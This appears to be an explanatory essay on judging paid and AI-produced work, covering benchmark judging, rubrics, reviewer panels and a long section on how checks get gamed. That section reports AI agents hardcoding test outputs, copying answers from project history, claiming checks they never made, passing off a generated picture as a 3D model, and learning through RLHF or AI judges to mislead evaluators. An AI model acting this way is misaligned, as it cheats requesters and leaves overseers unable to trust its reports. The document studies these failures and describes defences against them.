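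The professional's work gives the judges something definite to compare with, which helps most in design, where quality is hard to describe. An ordinary requester does not have a finished version of the job, but can instead show the judges similar work that they accepted in the past, if they have any.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

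Better models explain only part of the rise. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale AI's results page for the benchmark it built with the Center, gives a limit of $30 per project for the original set-up. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI system criticised its drafts, and Fable 5 revised them until the second system approved them or the money ran out.

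Outsiders cannot recheck most of the verdicts because the developers keep 230 of the projects private to stop AI systems from training on them. Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue entry, *Remote Labor Index*, gives "not enough info" instead of a rating.

### Agreement when nearly everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. That sounds excellent, but the AI systems at launch failed nearly every project. Suppose that two judges never open a file and each accepts 3% of the work at random. They will agree 94.2% of the time:

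0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942

The figure is weak evidence that these judges could recognise acceptable work, because careless judges could have reached it too. The actual judges were surely not guessing, though, since many of the faults were obvious.

A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

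Kappa is 0 for judges who agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for judges who always agree. The Remote Labor Index also had judges compare two AI systems' work and choose the better one or call it a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. This is clearer evidence that the judges were responding to the same qualities than the 94.4% agreement, even though the percentage is much lower. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

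The raw agreement rate becomes more informative as more of the work succeeds. If judges accept 16% of the work, chance agreement falls to about 73%, so 94% agreement would be impressive. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

When success is rare, a few mistaken acceptances can also distort the result. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of the failed projects, they would add about two successes to the six that Manus achieved. The researchers therefore rechecked all the AI work that the judges had accepted. This catches false acceptances but not false rejections, so a requester who does the same should also recheck a sample of the rejected work.

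### Scoring by rubric or judging the whole

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project and found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. In one example from the Center for AI Safety, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and untextured. The picture would have earned full marks on a rubric item such as "includes a realistic picture of the bathroom." To catch the fake, the rubric's writer would have had to think of requiring that the picture show the delivered model.

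Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether AI systems could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

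That does not mean that Epoch AI could hand over 65% of the work. It would hand over a task only at a score of 100%, and Hong and colleagues say that a person who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or returned for revision. An average score cannot show how many jobs are acceptable, because very different sets of results have the same average:

| Scores on 20 jobs | Average score | Jobs that meet every item |
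|---|---|---|
| All 20 score 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 10 score 100% and 10 score 30% | 65% | 10 |
| 13 score 100% and 7 score 0% | 65% | 13 |

The share of perfect jobs can't be higher than the average score, but it can be zero. If each job had 20 items and a worker met each item independently 95% of the time, the average would be 95% and only 36% of the jobs would be perfect. For 65% of them to be perfect, the worker would have to meet each item 97.9% of the time.

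Some items also matter more than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A worker could earn points for running an experiment, analysing the results and writing a clear summary, and still reach a false conclusion.

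Epoch AI also left out a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. The 65% therefore covers only tasks that the models could not yet do reliably. None of six models met the standard for employees in a newer round either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

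The 65% and the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% come from different jobs and count different things, so the gap doesn't show that one set of judges was stricter. A rubric score measures how much of a list the work covers, and the worker can use it to see what to fix. Judges who assess the work as a whole decide whether somebody would accept it as it is, which is closer to what a requester has to decide before paying. But the worker learns very little from that judgement unless the judges write down their reasons.

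A requester can ask judges to score the work against the rubric and then say separately whether they would accept it. A judge who would reject work that meets every item must name the fault. The requester can then decide whether the published criterion covers that fault or the judge has added a requirement.

A requester can give a submission zero for a serious fault, so that points earned elsewhere don't outweigh it. On its main measure, Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark for legal work, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

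### Comparing two pieces of work blind

Judges often find it easier to say which of two pieces is better than to say whether one is good enough. OpenAI used such comparisons in GDPval, a September 2025 benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks. Other experts then compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. They rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, which TechRadar's *Claude Opus 4.1 leads the pack in workplace tasks* reports as the model's win rate.

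A win shows only that the work beat one alternative. A client might reject both versions if the human one was poor, or accept both if it was outstanding. GDPval's experts also disagreed fairly often. According to a critique by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, they gave the same verdict 71% of the time on one subset.

Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human work in nearly half of its comparisons on GDPval. A month later, no system scored above 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of that difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval's prompts contained all the information a model needed, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often called for video or 3D models and took professionals much longer than a typical office task.

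The two benchmarks also differ in whether the judges knew which piece was the human one. GDPval's experts could not tell, except perhaps by its style. Judges for the Remote Labor Index knew, because they had to use the professional's piece as the standard, and this could have made them harder on the other piece. Both projects also tried AI judges, but neither considers them a full replacement for people.

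### Running a panel

A requester who needs a panel should look for judges who do this kind of work themselves. Each judge should get the brief, the published criterion and one question to answer, such as whether a reasonable client would accept the work as delivered. The requester should also hide where each submission came from. Names appear in file properties and comments as well as on the first page, and AI systems sometimes leave telltale files behind. METR deleted leftover debugging files before its maintainers saw the code, mainly so that the maintainers would not mark the code down because of those files. Each judge should see the submissions in a different random order, because an average logo looks better after three bad ones.

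The requester hides some work known to be good and some known to be bad among the submissions. The good pieces show how often the panel rejects sound work, and the bad ones show how often it accepts unsound work, which supplies the *s* and *b* for the formula above. A handful of pieces will reveal only serious problems with the panel. If it accepts seven out of ten good pieces, its true acceptance rate for good work could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The bad pieces should include some that look attractive, like the fake bathroom picture, because any judge will reject something as obviously bad as an empty file.

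Judges then record a verdict and their reasons before they talk to each other. If they discuss the work first, they may follow whoever speaks most confidently, and three verdicts will carry little more information than one. Discussion is useful afterwards, because one judge may have opened a file that the other two missed. The requester keeps both the first and final verdicts, and uses the first to measure how often the judges agree.

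A written reason should name the fault and where it is, so that someone else can check it. Reading the reasons together also shows which faults are common. From about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the AI work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% was inconsistent, such as a house that changed between pictures. Some work had several faults. If many workers deliver the wrong kind of file, the brief may be unclear.

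Adding judges reduces wrongful rejections only modestly. If each judge independently rejects 32% of sound work, the rate for METR's maintainers, a majority of three still rejects 24% of it, and a majority of five rejects 19%. The judges' errors probably aren't independent, because people in the same field tend to share dislikes.

Allowing one revision prevents more wrongful rejections. Even if the worker changed nothing, sound work sent to a new judge would fail both times only about 10% of the time (0.32²). The worker will usually also fix some real faults, since they now have written reasons for the rejection. But bad work gets a second chance too. If a judge accepts 10% of bad work, two attempts raise this to 19%, so the requester should keep the number of revisions small and announce it in advance.

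### The library judges its pamphlet merges

In the invented example, the better of the two remaining programs has listed 120 merges that involve rare local pamphlets. Pamphlets have no ISBN and often no date, so deciding whether two records describe the same edition takes judgement. The library adds 30 pairs of records that staff have already settled by comparing the copies on the shelf. Both records describe the same edition in 15 of these pairs and only appear to in the other 15.

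Two librarians judge all 150 pairs separately, without knowing which ones the library added:

| | Second librarian: same edition | Second librarian: different |
|---|---|---|
| First librarian: same edition | 120 | 9 |
| First librarian: different | 9 | 12 |

They agree on 132 pairs, or 88%. Each answers "same edition" for 86% of the pairs, so they would agree on about 76% by chance (0.86² + 0.14²). Kappa is therefore about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The library reads the reasons for all 18 disagreements.

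Four of the 18 are among the fifteen pairs that only look alike. Each librarian mistook a different two of them for the same edition, so at least one librarian judged each of the fifteen pairs to be different editions. The other 14 are merges by the program. In 11 of these, the printer had reissued a pamphlet with a new cover and the same text, and the library's published definition does not say whether that makes a new edition. The library decides that it doesn't, publishes the answer and does not count those merges against the program.

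A third librarian checks the remaining three merges against the pamphlets on the shelf and finds that one is wrong. The librarian also confirms that another merge is wrong, as the first two had already agreed. Staff can undo both merges before they take effect, but the library also sends them back to the worker with the written reasons. In both cases the program had ignored a part number in the title. The worker corrects the program, and the library draws a new random sample of merges from the revised program's log, because the fix could have caused errors elsewhere in the catalogue.

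## How acceptance checks are gamed, and what prevents it

The worker whose program ignored part numbers had made an honest mistake, and the librarians' written reasons were enough to get it corrected. Other workers, both people and AI systems, try to pass the check without doing the job. Detailed feedback helps them as much as it helps honest workers, so the requester needs other defences.

### Why workers game checks

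*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker has limited attention, so higher pay for one duty draws attention away from the others. A factory worker paid per item will make more items, but may take less care over each one or wear out the machines.

Suppose a shop pays $2 for each product description and counts the descriptions without reading them. A worker can spend 12 minutes on each and get 5% of them wrong, or spend 6 minutes and get 30% wrong. Each correct description is worth $5 to the shop, and each wrong one costs it $10 in returned goods.

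| In an eight-hour day | Careful work | Hurried work |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written | 40 | 80 |
| Correct | 38 | 56 |
| Wrong | 2 | 24 |
| Worker's pay | $80 | $160 |
| Shop's gain after pay | $90 | −$120 |

The worker earns twice as much by hurrying, and the shop loses money. Raising the rate to $3 makes this worse, because hurrying then earns the worker an extra $120 a day instead of $80. Even if the shop read everything and paid only for correct descriptions, a worker who hurried would still earn $112 a day, compared with $76 for one who didn't.

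A flat wage of $100 a day removes the reason to hurry, and the shop gains $70 a day from careful work. It also removes the reason to work hard, but if the worker slows down to 30 careful descriptions a day, the shop still gains $27.50 instead of losing $120.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job. The harder the rest is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured part should be. A fixed wage is awkward for crowdsourcing because a requester can't easily supervise strangers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured duties in one job and the remaining duties in another, which is more practical. For example, a requester could offer a prize for the most accurate program and pay somebody else a fixed fee to write the manual.

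Workers who shift effort towards what the requester measures aren't necessarily dishonest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking, but the students do learn those skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. The students' scores go up in both cases, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which teacher cheated.

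A measure fails as a target when there is an easier way to raise it than doing the work. People often sum up the problem with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". That is too sweeping, because a team that has to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres still needs a working spacecraft.

### What gaming looks like

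The mildest kind of gaming is to fit a solution to the cases the worker can see. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports this among AI agents whose work included training other models. Two agents, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 of the recorded instances. In 22 of those 24, the agent looked at which test items its model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The model's score went up, but nobody could tell whether the model had improved at anything else.

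A worker may also find the answers on a public website, in an old version of the files, or in the scores themselves if the requester gives too much feedback. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes working out the hidden answers from repeated scores to get a perfect score on the first stage of a medical imaging contest. The entry ranked fourth out of 848, although the first stage was mainly for practice.

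Some solutions interfere with the scorer. For example, if a program has to run fast and the scoring software runs in the same environment, the program may be able to alter the clock that times it.

Finally, a worker can misreport the work by claiming to have checked something they never looked at, or by passing off one thing as another. The attractive bathroom picture that didn't show the delivered 3D model was a misreport, whether or not the AI system meant to deceive.

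How often workers game a check depends heavily on what the task makes possible. In Open-Endedness Bench, no agent gamed a set of competition mathematics problems, but the automated monitor flagged most runs on another task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) compared the same four AI models on two earlier benchmarks. The models gamed 78 to 100% of tasks on one, whose tests contradicted the instructions so that only gaming could pass them, and at most 2% on the other. The study also found that agents tended to game harder tasks more often. A requester therefore can't assume that a model's gaming rate on someone else's benchmark will apply to their own task.

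### The PetFinder contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a contest on Kaggle to predict how quickly each animal would find a home. It planned to use the best entries to help shelters write more appealing profiles. About 2,000 teams took part, and in April PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners". The first-place team, BestPetting, won $10,000.

BestPetting's program already contained some of the answers. According to DataRobot, a company that sells machine learning software, the team had collected them from PetFinder.my's website. The team then disguised them among the program's functions, which had ordinary names. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the program used the true answer for only one pet in ten, so that its score would look realistic.

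Nobody noticed for nine months, until Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth in the competition, found the answers in the code after volunteering to help put the winning programs into service. He calculated that without them the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

Vice also gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its account. Correct answers for a tenth of the pets would remove roughly a tenth of the error, raising a score of 0.43 to only about 0.49. If the real score was near 0.49, it would not have looked suspicious to the organisers.

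Kaggle permanently banned the team member it considered mainly responsible. He offered to return the prize money and said he had cared about his Kaggle ranking, not the money, so keeping the prize small does not remove the temptation to cheat. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) reports that the organisers of three earlier contests expected a few academic teams and took few precautions. Within days, somebody had labelled an entire public test set by hand.

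Anyone could look up the answers on PetFinder.my's website, so guarding the test file would not have protected them. PetFinder.my could instead have scored the finalists on animals listed after the contest closed, because nobody would yet have known when those animals would find homes. Organisers can also remove leaked data if they discover the leak in time. In a Kaggle contest to predict the energy use of buildings, the organisers dropped one site from the final test after contestants found a public source for its data, according to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020).

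### What a gap between visible and hidden tests means

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure gaming by comparing AI coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The 30 tasks ranged from writing a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to writing the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each task had a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average. The agents could run these tests and revise their programs many times.

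Each visible test covered one feature. The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, used the same features in combination. For a database program, separate visible tests checked that it could join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test could require all of these in one query. The specification already called for such combinations, so a sound program should have passed both sets. The researchers then calculated

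gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs out of ten did not exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length accounted for only 21% of the variation in the gap (R-squared = 0.21), so a requester can't use it to predict the gap for a particular task.

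Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as gaming. They work for Weco AI, which develops coding agents, and some of them created AIDE, one of the search methods in the study.

In one of their runs, the agent certainly gamed the tests. Asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, it delivered 2,900 lines of code that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded the real compiler because the fake scored higher on the visible tests, and a requester who chose the best visible score would have done the same.

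Zhao and colleagues say that deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gaps between visible and hidden test results had a more ordinary cause. In one case that they say was not deliberate, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each feature separately, with no way for the features to share information.

Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. This would be expected if many of the gaps came from inability, because a poor programmer can fix failing tests one at a time without being able to design a system whose parts work together.

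The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside the study, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, even though nobody had fitted it to either set. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. Its developers had relied on a well-known test collection that contained only valid programs.

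*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study that planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, shows how often the any-gap rule can be wrong. It compared public and hidden accuracy in 824 runs, 135 of which a judge had labelled as gaming. The median gap was 25 percentage points in those runs and 0.5 points in the others. But 69% of the others also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data. An any-gap rule would therefore have flagged about 130 runs that gamed the task and 478 that did not, so it would have been right about only 21% of the runs it flagged.

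A large gap is a good reason to read the solution. If the hidden tests follow from the published criterion, it is also a good reason to reject the solution, whatever caused the gap. The gap alone doesn't justify accusing the worker of cheating.

### Auditing how agents passed

A requester who has a record of how the worker reached the solution can look for gaming directly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined records of 3,810 passing runs by AI agents on five benchmarks. The researchers work at Scale AI, which publishes one of the five, SWE-bench Pro.

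They call a pass unearned if no sound solution is behind it, whether the agent gamed the check or the check was too weak. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the record shows a definite workaround, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and a connection between the workaround and the grade.

In one violation, an agent assigned to write tests for a program fetched the project's own version of the test file from the internet. It asked for the text "verbatim" and used details from it in the submission. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The check missed this fault and passed the work, so the pass was unearned, but the agent had not cheated.

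A third agent opened an article about works of art and received only the introduction. It then claimed that the article gave an artwork's place in a list and said it had verified everything. This was probably fabrication, but Luo and colleagues did not call it a violation because nothing in the record showed that the false claim was the reason the agent passed.

An automatic scan looked for suspicious actions, and then an AI judge read every record. A second AI judge challenged the first one's verdict, and another model settled any disagreement. The judges treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it.

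These are the results for SWE-bench Pro, with the range in which the true rate plausibly lies:

| AI system | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
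| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The rise and the later fall are both too large to be chance, but they don't necessarily reflect changes in the models' honesty. The runs had different set-ups, and Luo and colleagues did not equalise the agents' access to the internet or to the project's history, which could contain the original fix. Most of the later fall was in copying from that history. Across all five benchmarks, these violations dropped from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra. Either better behaviour or a set-up that blocked access to the history could explain this drop.

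The comparison also covers only matched tasks that the systems had passed. An agent that stops copying may fail a task, which removes that task from the count. This explains little of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had 24 violations on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a single pass with a violation was enough to count the task as a violation. The extra attempts would make the rate for Opus 4.7 too high, so they can't explain the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

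Two researchers labelled only 39 of the runs. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a pass was earned, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was just 0.25, and one of them was consistently harsher. When they also separated violations from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, and the AI judges matched their verdict on all 31. These were presumably the clearer cases, and with only 31 of them, the judges' error rate on such cases could still be as high as 9%.

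The audit would change a requester's choice between the two Fable models. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so the older model looks much better. Excluding the passes that involved violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 and Fable 5.1 with 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of its 39 excluded tasks if it had been unable to copy, but its score doesn't show how many.

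### Defences and their limits

Hidden tests that combine the published requirements will catch a worker who has only tailored their work to the visible cases. These tests work best if the requester withholds them until nobody can change a submission. *Challenges in Representation Learning* recommends releasing the test items only after all entrants have frozen their programs.

OpenAI's audits found that hidden tests can also be too strict. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how an AI developer trained a coding model. It mentions AI judges that looked for hidden tests with unsupported assumptions and for solutions that exploited gaps in the tests.

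Zhao and colleagues made the combined tests visible to workers, with mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. More visible tests help workers who are capable of meeting them, but also give all workers more cases to fit their work to.

The requester can stop interference with the scorer by isolating it from the submitted work. The scoring system in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, rebuilds each program from its source code and ignores any finished copy the agent left behind. It also gives no credit if any tests fail to run, so an agent gains nothing by preventing a test from starting. The Beam developers scored each solution in a separate environment and removed the later history of the code, as Epoch AI does on SWE-bench Verified.

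Isolation does not help if the answers are public or the worker remembers them, and the platform can also leak data. In 2020 Kaggle found a fault that had exposed private scoreboard data, possibly for more than a year. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* (2020), Kaggle believed that one person had used it to gain an advantage in an earlier contest.

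Requesters can detect gaming that the scores don't show by inspecting how the work was done. In "Flavour of Physics", a Kaggle contest based on particle physics, 673 teams competed for $15,000. The organisers had added extra checks to rule out solutions that made no physical sense, but the top teams got round them and reached a perfect score. The organisers then examined the 20 leading solutions and found several that had not exploited the scoring, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). They had expected some gaming, so they had also set up a prize for the model that physicists judged most useful.

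Inspection takes time and can miss a well-disguised trick, as the PetFinder case shows. The requester should compare the worker's account with independent records, such as the commands an AI agent ran. When people do the work, such records may not exist, and demanding them would mean watching people work.

A requester can also reward workers for reporting flaws in the check. Suppose using a flaw would give a worker a 40% chance of a $10,000 prize they would not otherwise win, but the requester would catch them half the time. Using the flaw is then worth about $2,000 to the worker (0.4 × 0.5 × $10,000), so reporting it for a $2,500 reward pays more. A smaller reward may be enough if other workers could find the same flaw, because someone else might report it first.

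The reward should go to the first person to report a flaw that the requester can reproduce. Somebody still has to read the reports, and the curl project ended its bug bounty because so many reports were junk. A worker who wants a high ranking may also care little about the money.

The easiest defence is to state the rules. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, telling agents not to game the task made gaming less common but did not eliminate it. Most models gamed less when the instructions also gave more detail about the weakness they could exploit, so it may help to name the forbidden shortcut instead of just asking for honest work.

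Asking agents to review their own work for gaming is less reliable. In an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, agents reviewed their work each time their public score improved. The share of tasks on which the public score rose without real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but increased from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

### Repairing a check

When somebody finds a weakness in a check, the requester has to fix it without rejecting honest solutions. The Multi-step SWE developers attacked their own checks before using them. Whenever an attack succeeded, they added a new check and confirmed that it stopped the attack and still accepted the reference solutions.

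*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a way to automate finding and fixing checks that can be gamed. One AI agent tries to pass the check without solving the task, another repairs the check, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. Using this method, Luo and colleagues report that 16% of 1,968 tasks could be gamed. On one benchmark, the method cut the attacks' success rate from 62% to zero, although a different attacker might still succeed.

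The person who approves a repair should consider how it affects honest workers as well as cheats. The review rules in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) block any change that weakens a check without an equally strong replacement, or that demands more precision than the task does. They allow changes that relax unnecessary restrictions. The agent that tests whether a repaired task is still solvable is also warned not to game the task, because a false success would count as evidence that an honest solution exists.

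Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and found that retrying the original trick was not enough to show that a repair worked. In one task, the repair blocked the route by which an agent had reached a hidden test, so the old trick failed and the repair looked complete. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere, and in one of seven fresh attempts the agent found it. The researchers removed the copy and ran the task again with two models. No attempt reached the hidden test, and one passed honestly.

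Another task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each copied the answer from a different place on the internet, so the researchers cut off all internet access rather than block one address. They then gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, and the judges found that pass legitimate. If none had passed, the researchers would not have known whether the repaired task was still possible. A reference solution shows only that the check accepts a known answer, not that a worker can find one without the shortcut.

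Nine attempts are also too few to prove that the answer can't be reached. If each new attempt had a 28% chance of reaching it, there would still be a 5% chance that all nine missed it. After repairing a check, a requester should therefore keep auditing a few of the new passes, especially when a more capable worker or AI system joins.

### The library tests for memorised records

In the invented example, the library chose its two finalists by their scores on 2,000 practice pairs. The program that later listed the pamphlet merges found 98% of those practice pairs. It missed 4 of the 208 pairs on the hidden list, and the library allowed 5 misses, so it passed.

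The other finalist had found all 2,000 pairs during practice. On the hidden list it finds only 150, the same number as the simple program that merges records with matching ISBNs.

The library rejects this program because it misses 58 pairs. But the difference between 100% and 72% does not show whether the worker cheated, since an honest worker might have tuned the program too closely to the practice records. The library therefore takes 200 of the practice pairs, gives the records new numbers and changes a letter or two in the titles, but keeps the ISBNs the same. Each pair still obviously describes the same book, so a program that compares records properly should find nearly all of them.

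The successful finalist finds 195 of the altered pairs. The rejected program finds 144, which are the pairs with matching ISBNs. A programmer on the library's staff then reads the rejected program's code and finds a list of all 2,000 practice pairs, which the program checks before it compares any records.

The library asks the worker to explain the list before deciding whether to call it cheating, since a worker could have left practice data in the program by accident. For the next open call, the library will instead choose finalists by their scores on altered practice records, so that a program that has only memorised the examples can't take the place of one that works.

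## When the requester cannot judge the work unaided

The library's programmer found the stored answers by reading the code, but many requesters can't check the work they have paid for this way. A company might order a contract in a language none of its staff speak, or a charity might commission a study of whether its tutoring scheme raised exam marks. Both know exactly what the work should do, but neither can tell whether convincing work is correct. A worker who wants their approval may therefore gain more by making the work convincing than by making it correct.

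### Training on approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes the model give more answers of the kind they rated highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this also makes wrong answers harder to spot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

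In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For reading, a second model imitated human ratings, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

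Evaluators then judged work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For reading, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork and gave them three minutes per question. For programming, they hired 10 students, gave them ten minutes per program and let them run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
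|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the second row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random between the two possible answers.

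Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the reading task, the quotations and statistics that the trained models made up were more convincing, and their arguments contradicted themselves less. In the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to follow, so the students relied on running it, and faulty programs often passed all the tests the students wrote.

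*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the reading experiment. The training software had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to 482 tokens each, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The second model, which gave the rewards, saw none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate.

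They reran only one of the three set-ups, and did so without human evaluators. For the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be surprised if that explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that people who have only a few minutes can't check a long source either.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the results of AI developers' normal training. It is better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the rewards can't see the facts, and many requesters are in that position.

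A newer experiment at Google DeepMind did not involve a missing text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). A weaker AI judge read each problem and solution and set the reward without seeing the official answer. The rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model had learned which mistakes the judge would accept. A worker who revises and resubmits until an AI judge approves could learn the same thing, though more slowly.

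### Asking for work that is easier to check

Before looking for a better judge, the requester can split the work into parts that need less judgement. For the charity's analysis, staff can check that the right pupils are in the data and that the marks match the schools' records. They can repeat the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. They then need a statistician only to judge whether the comparison group was fair.

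Splitting the work into parts to check it is enough only if sound parts make a sound whole, so somebody has to check how the parts fit together and whether any are missing. Small doubts about the parts also add up, as they do with a long list of requirements.

The requester can demand evidence that takes little skill to check. This could be the exact passage and page of the source for a factual claim, the data and instructions for rerunning a calculation, or a computer-verifiable proof for a theorem. The requester still has to open the source, because a worker who makes up a fact can also make up a quotation. The evidence also has to support the claim. A successful rerun shows that the worker reported the result honestly, but the method may still be wrong.

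Sometimes the requester can test the results of the work without assessing the reasoning behind it. A manufacturer that can't read the Finnish version of its assembly instructions can ask a Finnish speaker to build a wardrobe from them, then check that it is assembled correctly. This works only if a bad solution would fail visibly, soon, and without doing much harm, so it is unsuitable for checking the dose in a medicine leaflet.

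If none of this settles the matter, the requester can hire an independent expert. *GDPval* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, reports that an expert review of a piece of AI work took an average of 109 minutes and cost about $86. A professional doing the work from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. The review cost about a quarter as much as the work, which is a lot for a small job but reasonable for an important one.

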